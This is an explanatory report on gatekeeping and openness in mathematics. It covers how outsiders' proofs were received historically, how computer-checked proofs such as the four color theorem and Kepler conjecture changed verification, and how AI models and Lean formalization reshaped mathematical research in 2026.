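# Gatekeeping and openness in mathematics as AI research tools spread

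## How people and results enter mathematics

Mathematics has no licensing board, so anyone may prove a theorem, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a proof becomes part of mathematics only once other mathematicians have read it, believed it and begun to use it, and they have little time. So universities choose whom to train, journals choose what to print, and departments choose whom to hire. This report uses "gatekeeping" to mean this selection, without implying blame, and "gate" to mean any point at which someone can admit or exclude a person or a result.

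In 2026 artificial intelligence made it easier for amateurs to find proofs, but it also created a new barrier for nearly all professional mathematicians, who could not use some of the models behind the year's largest results. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a paid ChatGPT subscription to settle a problem that had been open for 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The largest results, however, came mostly from inside the companies that build the AI models. In September an internal model at Anthropic produced a complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *FLT* (2026) on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on the same task by hand.

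### Five gates between a draft and a theorem

A new proof may come from an outsider, meaning someone without a research post or research training in the field concerned. Admissions committees control access to that training, based on grades and letters of recommendation, and a doctorate then takes roughly three to six years. Journals do not require a doctorate, but doctoral students learn which statements are already known and how experts expect a proof to look. They also gain a supervisor, who is often the only person with a reason to read their first draft.

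Access to the literature, software and computing time depends on money and affiliation, not on anyone's judgment of the applicant. A university library pays for journals that an outsider must buy or do without. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician can have a computer check a paper, provided they subscribe to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models existing at the time. Large proofs also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could run the check only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, he wrote in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

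Our outsider can then post a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has examined it. Mathematicians mostly use the arXiv server, where a new submitter needs an endorsement from an established author. Moderators check whether a submission resembles research and is in the right category, but not whether it is correct, so the decision usually takes days. The posting date settles priority, the recognition for having been first. Computational Complexity (2026), a long-running blog on theoretical computer science, observed that authors now also use computer-checked files as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

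A journal is much slower. An editor may reject the paper within weeks on a quick opinion from one or two experts. Otherwise the editor sends it to a referee, an expert who checks it for the journal, usually unpaid and anonymous. The referee reports on whether the proof is correct, new and important, and the editors decide. Several months is quick in mathematics, more than a year is common, and a long proof can take several years.

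Recognition is the last gate, and no single person controls it. Seminar organizers choose speakers, and an hour of questions from specialists quickly tests whether a speaker understands the argument. Other authors choose whom to cite. Hiring and prize committees then read the citations and recommendation letters, which can take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. A result can also gain recognition without journal publication. Grigori Perelman never sent a journal his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of those seven problems to be solved. Experts still spent about three years checking his preprints, but he was already known to them.

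### Two kinds of error, and why reputation stands in for reading

Selection can go wrong by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. With the same evidence, a stricter standard lets in less bad work but rejects more good work. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Mathematicians can count false acceptances far better than false rejections, because a wrong proof stays in the literature until somebody finds the mistake, while a correct proof that everybody ignored may leave no trace. OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows what happens with almost no gatekeeping. The company released 722 mathematics papers and has since retracted three of them because of a sign error, as Xena noted. The number of flawed papers may be higher, since those three reflect only the errors that people have found.

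A rough calculation shows why mathematicians do not simply read every proof and judge it on its merits. Let *p* be the probability that a proof is correct, *V* its value to a reader if it is, measured in weeks of the reader's own work, and *c* the weeks needed to check it. Reading is worthwhile when *pV* > *c*, and the easiest way to estimate *p* is by the author's reputation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a proof takes three weeks to check and would be worth 100 if correct. If the author's claims hold up half the time, the expected value is 50 weeks. If the author is a stranger and one such claim in a thousand is right, it is a tenth of a week, and the proof would have to be worth more than 3,000 weeks, nearly sixty years, to justify reading it. Reading only when *pV* > *c* is sensible for each reader, but it can leave a correct proof by a stranger with no readers.

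Two competent people can differ widely in that estimate, as became clear on November 20, 2026. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, released Alessandro Masullo's draft of a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broad extension of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Vakil said that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying the draft for months and that it looked good so far, and he added, "I have great faith in Brian's judgement." He did not say that he had checked it himself.

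Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that the post was a mistake because it implicitly gave the draft the authority of Vakil's office. Calegari did not identify a specific error either. He relied on Masullo's track record, recalling rumors from around 2017 that Masullo had claimed to have resolved several other great conjectures, but he warned readers to discount this heavily because he had never met Masullo. He also set aside AI-written reports of serious errors in the draft because ChatGPT often produces strong objections to things that are easy to fix.

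Both men were estimating *p* from secondhand information. Conrad's months of reading are better evidence than rumor, and he did that reading partly because Masullo had been his doctoral student. An outsider with the same manuscript would probably still be looking for someone to read it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form, found with the company's model Claude. He released it without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines written for Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalization.

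A computer check of a proof covers less than people tend to assume, because it does not establish that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. The more worrying case is a statement that is true but easier than the one intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), also notes that an accepted proof need not capture the intended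 problem and need not be new.

Checking the proof itself depends entirely on a small program called the kernel, which must approve each step. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers therefore recommend running several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

Volunteers did all of this for the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four findings:

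1. The statement was the right one. It already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

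In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded that one of the independent checkers went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Nobody had to trust Alpöge, who did not claim to have mastered the whole argument. In the calculation above, *c* had fallen from months of expert reading to some hours on a large computer.

How much a person must read before trusting a formal proof depends on the theorem. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and was already in the Mathlib library. For the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, Xena describes a proposed formal statement that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and a person has to read those before a proof would mean anything. A formal check can replace reputation as evidence that a proof is right, but reputation may still be needed to make people care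 about the result. When Johan Commelin considered formalizing a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians alive, he feared that the work would take a year or two and then be met with indifference. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the theorem's importance, and Scholze did, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported.

Language models and agents now write such proofs. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text that answers requests by producing text. An agent is a language model set up to work through a long task by running software, checking the result and trying again. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Christina Pagel (2026) compares groups of agents to a research team. The agents propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and work on many of them at once, with some agents supervising others, while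 a human frames the question and guides the work.

By December 2026 such systems had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics. Of the seven Clay problems, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved before that year. AI then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved the latter in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster gave a stronger solution in November. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May. Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computations are, in October. Pagel counts about three famous problems solved in each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. The thirteen include a candidate theory of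 quantum gravity. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry a good deal about hasty formalization but still call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

### What "open" can mean

In 1942 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the norms to which scientists hold one another, and his account is the usual statement of how science ought to treat newcomers and their results. Under the norm he called "communism", a discovery belongs to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Under "universalism", scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the nationality, class or personal qualities of the person who makes it. These are ideals, and anyone who chooses what to read by the author's reputation departs from universalism. Checking a proof with a proof assistant comes close to meeting that ideal, because the author's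 name plays no part in the check.

Communal ownership is harder to assess, because people use "open" for several different things. Openness means a low barrier at a gate, and in mathematics the barrier may stand in front of any of these:

- entry, meaning training, posts and a hearing for one's work
- the literature, meaning the papers and books one needs to read
- tools, including software, computers and AI models
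- results, meaning whether people publish what they have proved, with the proof
- unpublished ideas, meaning whether people talk about conjectures and half-finished arguments

Mathematics can be open in some ways while barriers remain in others. Anyone can download Alpöge's proof, but it adds little to the readable literature because he estimates that a prose version would run past 250,000 pages. The tools behind such results are not equally available either. Calegari could not say how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from "access to better models and more compute", but guessed that both played a part. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) point out that for-profit companies own the most advanced systems, and fear that unequal computing power will distort competition among mathematicians. They also credit shared,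 open libraries of formal proofs with drawing in many people who are not professional mathematicians.

Widely available AI tools may even raise the barrier to entry. If thousands of people can generate a plausible paper in an afternoon, the share of strangers' papers worth reading could fall, and editors would have more reason to look at the author's name first. Commelin and colleagues describe a publication system "strained to the breaking point", with AI-generated papers adding to the load. A mathematician who explains half of an unpublished argument at a seminar also runs the risk that a listener with a better model will work out the rest by the next morning.

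## How outsiders' proofs were received before AI

Mathematicians were reading strangers' proofs long before AI, and nearly all of those that claimed to settle a famous problem were wrong. How soon the few correct ones were recognized depended largely on whether a busy expert could quickly test part of the work or had heard of it from someone they trusted.

### The load of wrong proofs

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle (to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a straightedge and compass). According to Schubring's *Conflitos entre matemáticos profissionais e amadores* (2017), the Academy called this an act of humanity, because some amateurs were ruining their families over the problem. The Academy had no proof that the construction was impossible. Ferdinand Lindemann gave the first one in 1882.

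From 1828, Prussia's education ministry sent attempts to square the circle to August Leopold Crelle, the founder of a leading mathematics journal, who studied them and explained the errors to their authors. Crelle held that nobody could reject a solution in advance until someone had proved the problem impossible. Some authors ignored his explanations and sent new versions with new mistakes. The work was manageable because there were few authors, and Schubring counts only 40 between 1820 and 1890. Crelle's successors wrote shorter replies and later left most submissions unanswered. After Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle could not be squared, officials began asking the police whether the authors were insane, and in 1887 the police reported that one of them, a retired mason, was sane.

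The load grew after the Göttingen academy opened a competition in June 1908 for the 100,000 marks Paul Wolfskehl had left for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the rules, printed in French as *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), the academy considered only work that had appeared in a journal or was on sale as a book, and it would wait at least two years after publication before paying. In effect, this left the first round of rejections to editors and publishers. Authors avoided that screening by printing their own booklets, some only seven pages long, or by placing their proofs in newspapers and insurance trade papers.

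Popular accounts say that 621 wrong proofs arrived in the first year. Schubring, using the academy's archive, found that this figure includes letters of inquiry, and puts the actual solutions at about 100. Another 70 came in the second year and 63 in 1910. The estimated total is 5,000, most of which broke the rules.

Göttingen's mathematicians were not eager to read the attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem submitted for the prize, so the academy sent many to Berlin. There Albert Fleck, a physician who had studied mathematics for four years, looked for the mistakes at his desk, which colleagues called the "Fermat clinic". A German journal published 111 reviews of failed proofs between 1909 and 1911, nearly all of them by Fleck, and then stopped without giving a reason. By a well-known account, Edmund Landau at Göttingen had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first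 mistake, and had students fill them in. Fleck also found errors in attempts by Lindemann, who had proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Andrew Wiles, a professional mathematician, eventually won the prize and collected about 75,000 Deutschmarks in 1997, according to MacTutor's *27th June*.

Underwood Dudley, an American mathematician, studied a similar group in *A Budget of Trisections* (1987). Trisectors try to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass, which Pierre Wantzel proved impossible in 1837. Dudley found that they were mostly older men, often retired, who had met the problem in school geometry and thought "impossible" meant that nobody had managed it yet. Their constructions could be so accurate that a drawing would not reveal the error. Dudley recommended sending the trisector a computed table of the errors instead of arguing about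 impossibility.

Ignoring every trisection loses nothing, because no correct one exists. Fermat's Last Theorem had no such shortcut, and neither do most open problems.

### Correct work that waited

Srinivasa Ramanujan had twice failed college examinations and was a clerk at the Madras Port Trust when his results began to reach England in 1912. He already had supporters in India. The founder of the Indian Mathematical Society had recognized his talent, a district official had paid his living expenses, and the society's journal had printed one of his papers after the editor returned it more than once, as Hardy (1921) recounts in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan*.

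A former student forwarded some of Ramanujan's work to M. J. M. Hill at University College London. Hill (1912) replied that Ramanujan had fallen into "the pitfalls of the very difficult subject of Divergent series", since the three sums in question were all infinite. Ramanujan claimed, for example, that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. This is false for an ordinary sum, but a standard extension of the idea of a sum assigns the series that value. Hill recommended a textbook and explained how to submit a clear manuscript to the London Mathematical Society. Ramanujan still told Hardy that he was withholding his methods for fear that Hardy would react as Hill had.

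Two other eminent English mathematicians reportedly returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment, for unknown reasons. The writer C. P. Snow, who told the story, did not name them. *Baker & Hobson*, a page by the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai, traces the usual names, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, to a 1980 book.

In January 1913, G. H. Hardy of Cambridge received a letter from Ramanujan containing pages of formulas and almost no proofs. According to IMSc's summary of Snow's account, Hardy was at first bored and irritated, but he went through the formulas that evening with his colleague J. E. Littlewood, and by midnight they had decided that the author was a genius. They already knew some of the formulas, could prove others and could disprove a few, according to the University of Cambridge's *The man who taught infinity*. The letter therefore gave them many separate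 claims that they could test without knowing anything about the author. Hardy later argued that nobody could have had the imagination to invent the strangest formulas if they were false, and that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. Five days before he answered the letter, he wrote to the India Office about bringing Ramanujan to Cambridge, according to IMSc's *Hardy to Ramanujan*.

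Hardy's decision looks less obvious after reading his obituary of Ramanujan. The letter's most ambitious claim was a formula for the number of primes below a given number, with a negligible error. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's Indian work on primes was "definitely wrong", and that many of the results were false as well as the proofs. A competent reader who started with the primes would have had good reason to read no further.

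Kurt Heegner did get his proof into a journal, but publication did not help him much. He was a German private scholar who never held a university appointment, according to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*. In 1952 he published a solution of the class number one problem, which goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If one allows √−5, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians knew of nine systems built from the square root of a negative number in which factorization stays unique, and the problem was to show that there are no others. Heegner argued that any such system must produce a whole-number solution of *y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1), and then found all the solutions, which confirmed the list.

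The first reviewer of Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) reported that he could not understand the proofs in several places. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, calls the style "amateurish and rather mystical" and adds that in 1952 nobody still knew the relevant nineteenth-century textbook, by Heinrich Weber, well enough to appreciate the paper. Over time, this difficulty led mathematicians to believe that the proof was wrong. A conference in Colorado reaffirmed this view in 1963, the year Harold Stark came across the paper while working on his doctorate. The usual complaint was that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, says that this was "absolutely false" of the class-number proof, though Heegner did use the conjecture elsewhere in the paper.

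Heegner died in 1965. Stark and Alan Baker each published a solution soon afterwards, which led people to return to Heegner's paper. By the end of 1967, Bryan Birch was convinced it was correct, though he had to read Weber first and his German was not good. Samuel Patterson, who wrote a second review of the paper in 2011, thinks some of the skepticism was fair because the older work Heegner built on contained errors. But he also suspects that the leading German mathematicians would have tried harder with an established author. The result is now called the Heegner–Stark theorem, the name Caeiro and Darmon use.

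Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality went largely unnoticed for more than a year, even though an expert needed almost no time to check it, compared with months for Heegner's proof. Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the inequality in July 2014. It concerns darts thrown at two convex shapes that are symmetric about the same center, where the darts scatter around that center in a bell curve. Under the inequality, the chance of a dart landing in both shapes is at least the product of its chances of landing in each. Royen defined a function that equals this product when a correlation factor is 0 and the chance of landing in both shapes when it is 1, and showed that the function increases in between. Experts had tried for decades to prove the inequality with far more complicated methods.

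Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes how Royen's proof went largely unnoticed. Royen did not know LaTeX, the software mathematicians normally use, so he typed the paper in Microsoft Word and posted it on arXiv. Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years, saw at once that it was solved and helped retype the paper. Others were dismissive. Bo'az Klartag received three purported proofs in one email, found a mistake in one and set the rest aside, including Royen's. Royen had also chosen a little-known journal in India whose website listed him as an editor. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2017) called signs like these "genuinely reasonable filters" that happened to fail here.

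Royen's proof was already available to everyone on arXiv, but it gained wider recognition only after two insiders, Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak, reorganized the argument in December 2015 into a form that other insiders would read. The method was elementary, but in *Royen's Proof of the Gaussian Correlation Inequality* they found the original "not too easy to follow", partly because Royen had proved something more general and assumed that readers knew his specialty.

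### Work that found readers quickly

Yitang Zhang, by contrast, needed no sponsor. In April 2013 he sent the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He had a doctorate and taught at the University of New Hampshire, so he was an outsider mainly because specialists had never heard of him. *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that the editors found referees among the mathematicians then visiting the Institute and accepted the paper after about three weeks.

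Klarreich's 2013 article *Prime Gap* credits the editors' interest in Zhang's paper to its clear writing and "total command of the topic's current state of the art." Zhang refined a method of Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım that specialists already knew, so a referee could concentrate on what was new. Goldston, in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, described the paper's 55 pages as detailed and precise. Heegner's paper, by contrast, used old-fashioned vocabulary and relied on theory that few readers knew.

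Marjorie Rice had no university training in mathematics. In 1975 she read Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column on convex pentagons that can cover a floor without gaps, and began looking for new ones at home in California. A mathematician had announced in 1968 that the list was complete, but a reader of the column had already found a missing type. Rice invented her own notation and found four more. She sent her first discovery to Gardner, who passed it to the mathematician Doris Schattschneider, who deciphered the notation, checked the work and publicized it. Rice had a sponsor, and her claims were also easy to check. Anyone could test whether a pentagon tiles the plane by working through its angles and side lengths, or by cutting out copies and fitting them together.

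In 2022, David Smith, a retired print technician in England, found a 13-sided shape that seemed to cover the plane, but never periodically. Mathematicians had been looking for such a single tile for decades. Paper cutouts could make the claim interesting, but no finite patch could prove it, because a periodic pattern might still exist. Smith took the shape to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist who studies tilings, and they wrote the proof with Joseph Myers and Chaim Goodman-Strauss. They released it in March 2023 with Smith as first author. Because Kaplan found the shape worth a few hours on a computer, Smith never had to persuade a referee by himself.

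### What the cases leave unmeasured

These stories are a poor guide to how often mathematicians make either kind of error. People tell them because the work turned out to be correct and important and somebody eventually noticed. The stories still influence behavior. Wolfram says in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that he tries to skim unsolicited messages largely because he remembers Ramanujan. But the number of letters a person would have to read to find another Ramanujan can't be estimated from one example. The Wolfskehl files are closer to a full count. They contain thousands of entries and no correct proof by an amateur, though a large prize for one famous problem probably attracted worse work than outsiders generally produce.

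Experiments can test whether an author's name changes a reviewer's verdict on the same paper, though the clearest ones come from outside mathematics. In computer science, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) had each of the 500 papers submitted to a conference reviewed both by people who saw the authors' names and by people who did not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favorable recommendation by about 1.6, both for famous authors and for authors from top universities. In finance, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher had written together. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

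Hiding authors' names from referees does not reliably help outsiders. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank (1991) found that authors outside universities had lower acceptance rates when their names were hidden.

It is unclear how far this carries over to mathematics. A referee who checks a proof line by line has less room for prejudice about whether it is correct than a reviewer of a finance paper does. But referees also judge whether a theorem is important, and editors decide whether to ask someone to spend months checking the proof. Heegner and Royen ran into trouble at that earlier stage, when experts were deciding whether to read them closely, and an experiment on completed referee reports would not cover that stage.

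## Computer proofs and the change in what counts as checked

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem using a computer calculation that no person could realistically check by hand. Journals had to decide whether to accept such proofs, and over the next four decades some mathematicians came to trust a computer's check more than a referee's. But finding the proofs still took experts, so computer checking did little to open mathematics to outsiders.

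### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same color. Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while coloring the counties of England. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister with mathematical training, published a proof, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. Kempe's plan was still sound, and others eventually carried it out, as Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

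Suppose the theorem were false. Some maps would then need five colors, and one of them would have the fewest countries. The proof shows that this smallest bad map cannot exist, using two ideas:

- A configuration is a cluster of neighboring countries. It is *reducible* if a four-coloring of the rest of the map always extends to the cluster, perhaps after some swapping of colors. The smallest bad map cannot contain a reducible configuration, because without the cluster it is a smaller map, and four colors are enough for that.
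- An *unavoidable set* is a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them.

If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no bad map, because the smallest one would have to contain a reducible configuration, and a smallest bad map cannot contain one.

Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. He showed correctly that the first three are reducible, but his argument for the pentagon failed. Later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger clusters. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Six countries form a ring around it, and there are 31 essentially different ways to color them. Sixteen of these extend directly into the diamond, and color swaps turn the other 15 into colorings that extend. The work grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring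 of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings.

To prove that a set is unavoidable, Heinrich Heesch invented a method that Haken later named discharging. Each country with *k* sides gets a charge of 6 − *k*. One may assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and Euler's formula then implies that the total charge is 12. Suppose that a map contains nothing in the set, and that charge is moved between its countries, keeping the total the same. If every country ends up with a charge of zero or below, the total cannot be 12, so the map must contain something in the set.

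A small example is the 1904 result that if every country on a map has at least five sides, some pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. If none did, every neighbor of a pentagon would have seven or more sides. Each pentagon has a charge of 1 and can give a fifth of it to each neighbor. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need six pentagon neighbors to end above zero, but then two of them would touch. Larger countries start even lower. No country would end above zero, so a map without such a pair can't exist.

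Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois needed 487 discharging rules, which they applied by hand to about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged countries, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took 1,200 hours. If it could not settle a configuration within 30 minutes on the faster of their two machines, they dropped that configuration and found substitutes. They estimated that one person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for one difficult configuration by hand.

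The division of labor between mathematicians and computer had been less clear while Appel and Haken were searching for the method. From late 1972 they ran trial versions of the discharging on a computer and revised the program every two weeks or so. They recalled that "it began to teach us things about how to proceed that we never expected." When the method ran into trouble in late 1975, however, Haken thought of letting charge jump over hexagons, and he and Appel carried out the final version themselves.

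Appel and Haken also had a computer. Heesch had been collecting reducible configurations since the 1940s and had told Haken about his methods. But he had lost his university career in the 1930s after objecting to Nazi work camps for would-be professors, and had taught in schools for twenty years. Wilson writes that Heesch had little influence and that his requests for computer funding did not get the consideration they deserved. Wilson adds that probably no institution other than Illinois would have given anyone 1,200 hours of computer time.

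### Proof or experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the whole proof of this theorem, and the reason to believe the rest was a computer's output. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment, like a result in physics. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues accept "Simon says" as a proof because he has always been right.

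Haken had already addressed the point at a 1978 congress in Helsinki, in remarks that Gamburd (2026) quotes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. He agreed that a computer run can be regarded as a physical experiment, but denied that an experiment could be part of a proof. He held that the proof was the finite sequence of elementary steps, which the computer could print out on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" This view keeps the old definition of proof but does not fully answer Tymoczko, because readers still relied on the run to believe that the 30,000 pages would be correct.

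A more practical reply compared error rates. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* says that the theorem could still be false only if there is an error in the mathematical reasoning or in the hardware or firmware of every computer that ran the test. The second is hard to believe once different people have run different programs on different machines. Human proofs can also be too long for anyone to survey. Gamburd's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which fills some ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors and which no one person has read. Secco and Pereira (2017), who reconstruct the philosophical debate, think that some of the supposed problems dissolve once one distinguishes proofs from experiments as Ludwig Wittgenstein did.

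The part of the proof done by hand was at least as worrying as the computer part, which the philosophers concentrated on. Readers faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. Ulrich Schmidt spent a year checking about 40 percent of the discharging part for a master's thesis, and 15 errors needed correction. Appel and Haken said they had repaired every reported error within two weeks. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah and colleagues, 1994), Morris Hirsch of Berkeley was still asking whether the theorem was proved "in the same sense as, say, the prime number theorem."

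Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up, and decided it would be more useful to write their own. Their version, published in 1997, follows the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, admits that their proof still depends on a computer. It relies on the computer more than the earlier proof did, because they also gave the machine the unavoidability argument, written out in about 13,000 lines that a person could in principle read. Two of Thomas's students each wrote a new program for one half of the computation, and a student elsewhere confirmed both halves. The whole check took a few hours on ordinary equipment. Thomas called the chance of the same computer error occurring on every system "infinitesimally small" compared with the chance of a human error in so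 much case-checking.

Even independent programs might not have done exactly what the paper required. In 2005 Georges Gonthier ruled out that possibility by formalizing the proof of the four color theorem, including its programs, in the proof assistant Coq. According to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), this removed all remaining doubts. Mathematicians had answered the objection by giving computers more of the proof, in a form that made mistakes easier to find.

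### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid stack of cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof. Thomas Hales published counterexamples to Hsiang's work. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the dispute made the field "toxic" for a few years.

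Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998. They divided space into cells around the balls, which reduced a problem about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbors. In a later version of the argument, the balls have radius 1, so the centers of two touching balls are 2 apart. A neighbor scores 1 if it touches the central ball, and its score falls steadily to 0 as the distance between centers grows to 2.52. The conjecture follows if the scores around a ball never add up to more than 12.

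Any arrangement that broke this limit would have to fit one of finitely many patterns. One program lists the patterns, a second rules them out one at a time, and a third proves the nearly one thousand inequalities the argument depends on. The original proof consisted of a long text and this kind of code.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to an account by Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific claims, found all of them essentially correct, and became strongly convinced that the approach worked. But they could not reliably check every step. Hales writes that after years of trying they were exhausted and quit.

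The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. The editors adopted a policy that the computer part of a proof "may not be checked line-by-line", and that they would examine the precautions the authors had taken against error. They were now judging such proofs partly by how careful the authors had been. Hales and Ferguson, for instance, had each written their own code for the inequalities and compared the results.

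Hales found this unsatisfying. In January 2003 he had announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof and so, in his words, "bypass the referees." A large international group finished it in 2014 after an estimated 20 years of combined work. Its half million lines are mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the inequalities take about 5,000 hours of processor time.

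The group corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious error in the most difficult estimate. They had rewritten so much of the 1998 proof that they verified a different proof. One of Hales's revisions had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up space, but it required more cases and longer computations. That trade suits a proof assistant, though a referee would have been unlikely to welcome it. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) makes the same trade for the four-color theorem, using 2,822 configurations so that a simpler kind of reducibility is enough for all of them.

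Flyspeck's list of patterns came from a different proof assistant, Isabelle. Someone translated the statement of that result into HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light takes the translated statement as an assumption. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project.

He also told *New Scientist* that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process." But when the group submitted its paper on Flyspeck, an anonymous referee still reran the verifications, including the long one. The referee's job no longer depended on being able to follow the whole argument.

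### Should a proof convince or explain?

While Hales was starting on the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians were arguing about a different threat to the meaning of "proved". Physicists such as Edward Witten were making striking mathematical claims without rigorous proofs, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics*, proposed welcoming such work but keeping it clearly separate from proved mathematics.

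Authors would either give complete proofs or say that their work was incomplete. In speculative papers, they would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally put a warning in the title. A major share of the credit would go to whoever later proved the result. Journals would stop publishing announcements of results unless they had already accepted the full paper.

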